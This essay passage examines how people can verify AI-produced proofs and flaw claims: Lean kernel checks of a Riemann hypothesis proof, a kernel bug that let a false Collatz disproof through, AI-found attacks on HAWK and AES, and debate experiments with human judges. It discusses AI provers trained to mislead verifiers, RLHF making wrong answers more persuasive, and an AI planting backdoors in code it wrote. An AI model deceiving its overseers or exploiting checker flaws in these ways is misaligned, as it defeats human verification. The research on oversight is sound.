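Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can fail to match the informal one, using two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

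Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it, more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit Alpöge's argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) prints the definition in two lines: if zeta of *s* is zero, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition has to exclude 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics, because Lean assigns every function a value everywhere.

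Checking that the code compiles needs a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all of Alpöge's files without an error on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical exported proofs.

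*Does the code prove that statement?* A file can contain a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" while another of the 175,187 files redefines the terms in it. The community therefore wrote a separate challenge file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file.

*Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did several other kernels written in different programming languages. Sutherland reports that one of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and got the same result (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The kernels worked from exported data, so code hidden in Alpöge's files could not interfere with them.

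Sutherland also listed the runs that had problems. Two checkers, in the versions that came with Lean, could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of one of them accepted the whole proof. Another checker reached its time limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. None of these checkers found an error in the proof.

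Twelve referees had failed to finish checking Hales's proof in four years, and these volunteers finished checking Alpöge's in about a day. The proof is a chain of millions of steps, all of which must be correct. Debate protocols based on random checks handle this kind of argument worst, but a kernel can handle it because it checks every step.

The case also partly answers whether a slightly superhuman system could produce arguments that people cannot verify. Nobody could have verified this proof by reading it, yet people had better grounds for believing its conclusion than they have for most theorems in journals. They had verified that the Riemann hypothesis is true but had not learned why, and none of the four questions covered the reason.

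### What the computer cannot check

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because people had already put a short statement of it into a trusted library. Of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October, 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed that every paper with Lean code had been verified would have been wrong about these 38 or so.

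Sometimes the statement itself is too long to check at a glance. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks the concepts involved. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

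In his view, the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This is a good argument, but it would not catch a mistake that made the list too broad. Such a mistake would leave a theorem that is true, easier to prove and weaker than the real one.

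The same difficulty arises in Wentworth's example of a formal proof that a refrigerator is the best one for him. A kernel could check every step in moments, but somebody would first have to write a challenge file that defines his long-term values, and he could not tell whether the definition was right. With a formal proof, people check whether the statement means what they intend instead of whether the argument is correct. That is usually much easier in number theory, but it may be just as hard for a claim such as "this AI system is safe to deploy".

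A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A student might claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The claim is true, but the factorization is wrong, as setting *x* to 0 shows. The correct one is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but this is no evidence for the argument the user had written.

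Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, which shows that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the paper limits how quickly a function can vary, given a limit on its input. To control *m* derivatives of the function, the paper needs *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it assumes more and proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the formal proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct, so reviewers should referee the paper like any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but anyone who wants to reuse one of its lemmas cannot assume that the Lean code has checked it.

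The mismatch in the lemma was easy to confirm. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, and in less than three and a half minutes it pointed to the relevant lines in both versions. A reader then mostly had to compare a 4 with a 5. Christiano and Leike hoped for this division of labour, although Bastounis and colleagues had already narrowed the search to one lemma.

Translating mathematical prose faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities, and their paper also has a theoretical result that this is in general harder than deciding whether programs halt. Christiano's answer to Wentworth's halting program applies here too, because a reviewer who cannot tell what a sentence means can send it back to its author.

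### A false disproof

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance.

The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs that let the disproof through. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the problem. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

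Somebody had reported and fixed nanoda's bug a week before the report about Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. Kernels with a shared origin can also share errors. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design.

This false argument had passed the standard checks, but its flaw was very easy to confirm once Gopinathan had done his work. Anyone could run his short proof and see the kernel accept something obviously false, without knowing anything about the Collatz conjecture. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one is useless until somebody repairs it. The contradiction demonstrates the bug, much as a working attack demonstrates a flaw in other software.

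Finding the flaw was harder, though the subject may have helped. Most mathematicians believe the Collatz conjecture, so a disproof invites suspicion. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used a similar bug would have reached the conclusion most of them expected. Checkers therefore need to be reliable enough that people don't need a surprising conclusion to notice an error.

After the episode, an OpenAI researcher helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI that specializes in security. It found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda would have caught. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. The strictest checks are meant to stop a malicious AI prover, which is still mostly hypothetical.

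### Checkers with their own proofs

Adding more kernels makes a shared bug less likely but does not rule one out. The better remedy is a kernel with a proof of its own correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two that became part of Lean in October.

Con-leche is a kernel written in Lean. It comes with a proof that, for any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts, some structure in ordinary set theory satisfies them all. Since no structure can satisfy a contradiction, con-leche cannot accept one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel and addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent. Con-leche is also fast, and checked Alpöge's whole proof in three minutes and 15 seconds.

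Before a computer can run con-leche, another program has to translate it into machine instructions, and that program may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to rewrite con-leche in Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A translation bug would now have to affect two separate sets of tools in the same way to go unnoticed.

The proof about con-leche still assumes that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. A verified kernel also does not protect against a misleading statement in the challenge file.

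Claude also had a part in nearly every stage. It found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge, and it wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which are older programs by other developers, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If only con-leche had accepted it, a model would in effect have approved its own work, which would be a serious weakness. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported proof and rerun the checks.

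Size may become a greater problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far. If rechecking takes too much computation, people may go back to relying on a single kernel.

Some researchers expect a flawed proof to get through anyway. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager that within a year, somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes them at least 48 hours to recognize as flawed. The flaw could be a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean. The wager is useful because it measures the difficulty in hours, as Christiano had wanted. However, it measures how long people take to find a flaw, and they might then confirm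 it in minutes.

### Believing a theorem without understanding it

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification would never give people real confidence in a result. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this with a formal proof because it is too long and dull. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli has defended a related view, that a mathematical justification must be one that other trained people can follow. On either view, 17 million lines that nobody has read are not yet mathematical knowledge, even if every line is correct.

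The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a milder version of the objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and says he does not *know* that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He also thinks mathematicians learn by doubting. Someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will come to see why two is the limit. A certificate from Lean removes the doubt without providing that insight.

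Others think a certificate is enough for knowledge. The philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argued in 2024 that people can gain mathematical knowledge from a completely opaque AI, and from proofs too long for anyone to survey, if a program has verified the proofs by doing what a patient human checker would do, only faster. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expected Alpöge's proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, though he also thought that distilling the proof's ideas would take years.

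The certificate's defenders have the better case on whether to believe the theorem. Mathematicians constantly rely on results they have never checked, and trusting a referee is also an appeal to authority, one with a worse record than trusting a kernel. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were also wrong to expect that nobody would take an interest in formal proofs, since dozens of people rebuilt Alpöge's within a day. But the social process they described has partly shifted to arguments about kernels, definitions and statements, which do not examine the ideas in the proof.

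An overseer who only needs to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example because another theorem assumes it, can rely on the certificate. But the certificate gives very little help in judging a similar argument that nobody has formalized. Overseers will usually have to judge unformalized arguments, because in most fields almost no arguments are formal.

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof that they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all of them accepted it. At a line a minute, reading it would take about eight months of full-time work instead of 140 years. A longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, includes explanations for human readers.

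Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems never used, but Jay reports that this could remove only about 8% of it. Nearly all of the 17 million lines contributed to the proof, though in a very roundabout way. Alpöge's announcement said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, and he suspected that most of those pages were unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The length of an AI's first argument is therefore a poor guide to how long the argument has to be. An overseer who receives an unreadable argument can ask for a shorter version, and in mathematics a kernel can check that the rewriting introduced no errors.

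A proof of 76,000 lines can still be hard to understand. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and explains the overall plan:

1. Show that certain weighted sums over prime powers stay below a particular bound throughout very long ranges of numbers.
2. Show that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push such a sum above the bound, so that there is no such zero.
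3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros on the other side as well.

The last two steps use fairly familiar methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which draws on several large areas of modern number theory. Michael Rubinstein began a conventional account of the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November his draft had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the bound in the first step, and reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language. The draft does not fully prove any of them, and it refers the reader back to the Lean code for some of what it needs.

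## Software flaws and broken ciphers

Few arguments about software come with a formal proof, but, as Christiano told Wentworth, people can often check whether a claimed flaw is real by running an attack, even if nobody has followed the reasoning behind the claim. The simplest cases come from cryptography. In September 2026, the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit challenge number that nobody had publicly factored. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Lu said almost nothing about his method, apart from a possibly joking reference to paper and pencil. One division confirmed the result without any knowledge of the method.

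Sixteen days later, Weis and Claude factored RSA-896, the 270-digit number discussed earlier. Readers can check the last three digits by hand. The two factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Readers don't have to trust Weis, Claude or the software they adapted to accept the result. But it settles a claim about only one number, and showing that a whole encryption method is weak is harder.

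### Tricks that are easy to explain

Christiano had asked for a vulnerability that is hard to verify even after someone points it out. The deceptive programs he had looked at came from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write short C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave. The 2015 contest asked for a program that compares radiation readings from a nuclear warhead with a reference pattern and reports some false matches. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, two files defined a number as taking up different amounts of memory, so one file misread the numbers it received from the other. A reviewer could read both files carefully and miss this, but can confirm the mismatch in minutes once they know which two definitions to compare.

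These entries show how much easier it can be to confirm a flaw than to find it. They are weaker evidence that hard-to-confirm flaws are rare. The contest favours short programs and tricks that look like honest mistakes, and a trick that took the judges a week to understand would probably not win.

### What convinced the designers of HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The signer uses a secret key, and others check the signature with a public one. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and outside cryptographers.

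The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of recognizing a simple lattice that has been disguised. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of this lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size. They did not have such a symmetry, but in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found one and a way to compute it from the public key.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work.

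The designers received a proof and a program as evidence. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, proves that for every size of HAWK, an attacker can recover the key by solving a standard lattice problem in about half the dimension that earlier attacks needed. Straznickas and Weis also released a program that takes a few hours on one server to recover keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target. The program then signs a message with the recovered key, and HAWK's own reference software checks the signature.

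But nobody had proposed using HAWK-256 in practice. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the estimated number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still far too many to carry out. Running the program therefore could not show directly that these two versions were weaker than claimed. That conclusion depended on the proof and on estimates of the computation an attack would need.

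The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the team confirmed the attack roughly halves the block size, a measure of how hard the lattice problem is. The team added that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Anthropic had thanked the team for helping to verify the result but did not say whether they had reviewed the proof, run the code or both. Straznickas and Weis thank the team for reviewing the work and for advice on crediting earlier research, which suggests that the team read the derivation closely. Most likely, the derivation convinced the team, and the working program made a serious mistake in it hard to believe.

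They also had much longer than a day, because Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June. But Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company that followed the discussion on NIST's mailing list, reports that another cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication.

The mathematics was familiar, which helped. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent estimates that only one modest step had been missing, and HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas notes that a human reached similar results later that week. The case is good evidence that specialists can confirm an AI's discovery when it goes only slightly beyond their own work, but much weaker evidence that they could confirm one that uses ideas they have never seen.

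### Attacks that nobody can run

A month before the HAWK attack became public, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues described a different and far more damaging one in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026). It would have recovered the key in polynomial time if four assumptions from number theory were true, but the team had not yet tested them by experiment.

*HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) reports an attempt to implement the attack. Saarinen's talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two days of work with AI models and perhaps a few hundred prompts. On a toy problem of size 8, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded. At size 16, none of 51 did, but this means little by itself, since 51 trials would all fail about 70% of the time even if the success rate had stayed the same. The stronger evidence was that a quantity governing how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold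 when the size doubled. At the rate Nelson and colleagues had claimed, it would have grown roughly eightfold. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption.

In this case the alleged flaw was a false alarm, and an attempt to run the attack exposed it within ten days. Saarinen settled the matter by testing a prediction of the argument on examples small enough to compute, not by reading the argument or running the full attack.

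Anthropic's second result was harder to check. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, scrambles a message in ten rounds when it uses its shortest keys. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview found a way to speed up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impossible in practice because it needs about 2^105 encrypted messages chosen by the attacker. Researchers ran a complete attack on a miniature cipher and measured parts of the attack on the real one, but had to establish the rest by reasoning.

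The model needed about a week to find the method. Anthropic reports that two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Checking the method and writing the paper took them several hundred hours. The result comes fairly close to what Christiano asked for, because capable people had a full description of the weakness and still needed a long time to confirm it. But the researchers were not cryptographers, and the hours included learning the subject, so specialists might have needed far fewer. The researchers did eventually confirm the method, so the case is still within Christiano's scale of hours, near the hard end.

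The same model found an attack that breaks a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour. Anthropic's researchers can pick a random key and watch the attack recover it. They are much more confident in this result than in the AES one, although they don't yet fully understand why some keys are harder to recover than others.

Other claims are even harder to demonstrate. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes an algorithm that would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Three researchers refuted the claim in August by proving that the algorithm discards information it needs, so no repair to Simon's argument could save it. In November, a panel of cryptographers faced a similar difficulty with a quantum attack that Anthropic had found on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s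 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack matters because of how slowly security would grow with key length, which no single run could establish even if a large enough quantum computer existed.

Whoever finds a flaw sometimes has good reasons to keep the details secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but published no technical details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If one of the weaknesses let the companies solve a public challenge, they could publish the solution and keep the method secret, as Lu did with RSA-260.

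### The people who receive the reports

Confirming one flaw may take minutes, but maintainers of popular software receive many reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025, he wrote that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless text written by AI, and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of his seven-person security team usually looked at each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it. Even if only three people spent half an hour each, the team would spend about 30 hours reviewing reports for every real vulnerability. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

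These reports were bad objections that sounded convincing. Most were not hard to refute, but each one took far more of the maintainers' time than the sender's. A dishonest critic could exhaust human judges this way without fooling them.

Within months, better AI had greatly improved the reports but worsened the shortage of maintainers' time. By spring 2026, Stenberg was saying that he received far less rubbish, but so many good reports that he spent hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that they had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. The kernel maintainers had to bring in more people to help.

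A test case that the maintainer can run saves much of that time. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude to search Firefox for bugs for two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports, with small test cases that triggered the bugs. Mozilla's engineers could reproduce the problems quickly and began fixing them within hours. They classed 22 of the bugs as security vulnerabilities and the other 90 as ordinary bugs. A test case that crashes a browser proves that there is a bug, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker could use it, which takes more skill than confirming the crash.

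Qtonic Quantum reports that several cryptographers discussing HAWK on NIST's mailing list called for a similar rule in their field, under which AI-assisted claims would have to come with a machine-checkable proof or a working attack on a scaled-down target. One warned that there would otherwise be more claims than people could ever agree on.

### "This code has no flaw"

No demonstration can show that a program is free of flaws, because a failed attack shows only that one attack failed. Suppose a large program has 100 vulnerabilities, any one of which may be enough for an attacker, and a review catches each independently with probability 95%. The review will miss five on average, and the chance that it misses none is about 0.6%.

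A second review with the same tools will tend to miss the same five vulnerabilities, and the falling number of reports will look like progress. The fixes are also new code and may contain new mistakes.

In 2024, researchers found a symmetry that broke one of the assumptions behind HAWK's security. The designers amended the assumption to exclude that symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles presented their 2025 results as grounds for confidence in the new version. But the amendment dealt only with the symmetry that people knew about, and the discovery of another one ended HAWK's candidacy.

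Saarinen is more hopeful about the long run, because "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". If defenders search their software with the best available models and fix everything they find, attackers with similar models should find little. This argument works well for ordinary attackers, who have to search for flaws as defenders do, but poorly for an AI system that wrote the software and planted a flaw to keep a way in. Such a system doesn't need to search for the flaw, and the work on undetectable backdoors shows that searching for it can be hopeless for everyone else.

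One remedy is formal verification, which proves that a program always does what its specification requires. Such a proof covers every possible input, so it rules out whole classes of flaws that testers would have to find one at a time. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, a team in Australia finished a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the necessary tools. AI is now greatly reducing the work such proofs require, and Saarinen expects even casual programmers to start using methods that used to be too laborious.

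A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification covers everything the user needs. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input.

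Experts make subtler omissions of the same kind. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to attack the standard procedure that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on encryption keys, although other researchers had proved it secure more than a decade earlier. The proofs were correct, but they did not cover how a device installs a key once it has one. The same year, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, and none was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

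An overseer who demands a proof from an untrusted AI programmer therefore still has to read the specification and list what it leaves out. This takes a few minutes for a sorting program, but for an operating system or a web browser, the overseer has to anticipate everything an attacker might do, including attacks nobody has tried yet.

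## Experiments with human judges

When neither an attack nor a proof checker can settle a dispute, somebody has to weigh the arguments. An OpenAI team ran debates between people in 2019 and 2020 but reported no final figure for how often its judges were right. Several groups have since measured judges' accuracy, using people as judges and either people or AI models as advisers.

In most of these experiments, the judge has less information or less time than the advisers, some of whom argue for a wrong answer. The experimenter, who knows the right answers, counts how often the judge is right and compares that with how often judges are right alone or with another kind of help. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra called this approach "sandwiching" in 2021, because the AI's ability lies between that of the judges and that of the experts who know the answers.

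### A story the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The passages are mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In one, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a writer defending the wrong answer argued that masters who want their captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters.

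Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each answer and found that this did not make them more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals. Sixteen judges, the better half of a larger group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could look things up in the story. They were right 74.8% of the time with a few relevant extracts but no arguments, and 72.2% of the time when they also had arguments and rebuttals. This difference could easily be chance.

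In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the entire story from the judges and let them continue a debate for as many rounds as they liked, though prolonging it slightly lowered their score. The two debaters had read the story and could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and most came from New York University's debate team. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and for a wrong one in the rest. Michael and colleagues intended this setup as a worst case of RLHF.

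On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would appear about one time in 25. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the single-adviser sessions began months after the first debates and involved a somewhat different group of people.

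Michael and colleagues read every debate in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer and recorded one or more reasons for each mistake. Their tally comes close to the measurement Christiano wanted. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, so the judge may never have learned of the flaw. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it. Since judges were wrong in 16% of debates, they missed a clear and correct argument in about 6% of all debates. Michael and colleagues attributed these cases to inattention. So on questions about short stories, judges seldom failed to recognize a good objection.

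The same experiment also tested GPT-4 as debater and adviser. With GPT-4, debate had no advantage, as judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted the story poorly and was bad at deception. When it argued for a wrong answer, it misled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human advisers.

With a newer model and more effort, debate also showed an advantage when the debaters were AIs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the judges saw the one that another model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Their confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on about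 two thirds of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. Letting the judge ask the debaters questions made no difference.

The title of their paper refers to a second result, that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This happened because persuasive models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. But Khan and colleagues measured both trends with AI judges. They tested people only with strongly optimized debaters, so their work does not show that human judges would do better as debaters become more persuasive.

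### When both sides can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to create experts, but these experts are unusual because they reason no better than the judge. They only know more facts, which a quotation can supply. Once the honest debater quotes the line in which the ship talks about its masters, the judge has the same evidence as the debaters. A superhuman system might instead draw a conclusion from evidence the judge has already seen, so there would be no missing line to quote.

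The results also depended heavily on the software that marked quotations as genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. A quotation marked as genuine gives the judge evidence that neither debater could have made up. Arguments about whether a research plan will work often lack evidence of this kind.

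Judges in this design cannot read the paragraph before a quotation to check whether it changes the quotation's meaning, whereas someone supervising an AI's work could usually open the files. In this respect, the judges' task is harder than real oversight would be. An information gap can therefore make judging easier or harder than a gap in reasoning ability would, by an unknown amount.

Chess offers a gap in skill rather than information, because both players can see the whole board. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested testing whether a weak player benefits from expert advice that may be dishonest, and volunteers on the forum LessWrong turned the idea into a game called deception chess. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win, while three advisers, all much stronger than the player, recommend moves and argue about them. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two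 want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which.

The weak player is like an amateur Go player who sees a strong reply to a move and cannot tell whether it refutes the move. The dishonest advisers can also offer lines against good moves that are just as concrete as the honest advisers' lines. The game therefore directly tests whether a person can confirm a flaw found by someone more capable.

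The chess test has been very small so far. Volunteers have written up only a few games, with different players, and a game's result is a poor measure of how well the player judged the advice. If a game has six moments at which bad advice would lose, a player who chooses correctly nine times in ten will get all six right only 53% of the time. A better experiment would record every move the advisers disagreed about, ask the player for a verdict on each, and score the verdicts with a chess program. A few dozen games would then give hundreds of judgments, and the experimenter could vary how much stronger the advisers were than the player. This would come close to measuring how often a slightly superhuman adviser could get a person to accept bad advice.

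### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also studied a difference in skill, this time between a large model and a small one. They first trained the large model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, such as word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. The answers were still right, but the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

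Their remedy has three steps, which they repeated for several rounds:

1. Train the small model, called the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the large model, called the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
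3. Add the new solutions of both kinds to the verifier's training examples.

The helpful solutions became easier for people to judge as the rounds went on, even though no people took part in the training. The Decoder reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. The sneaky solutions became harder to judge as the mistakes in them shrank from obvious nonsense to, for example, one phrase turned into the wrong equation. The finding about sneaky solutions is less certain, since Kirchner and colleagues say it came from a pilot study with design flaws.

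With this method, the helpful model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a drawback they call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second one rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

One result counts against the hope that a slightly superhuman system would be easy to supervise. The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out that they had chosen poor training settings.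 If they are right, a small gap in ability can hinder supervision as well as help it. People don't resemble language models closely, but an AI trained on a great deal of human writing may still predict their mistakes quite well.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF had the opposite effect to training for legibility, making wrong answers harder for people to detect. They separately analyzed questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that only the presentation had changed. On reading comprehension questions, the share of these wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. On programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. People spent slightly more time judging the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

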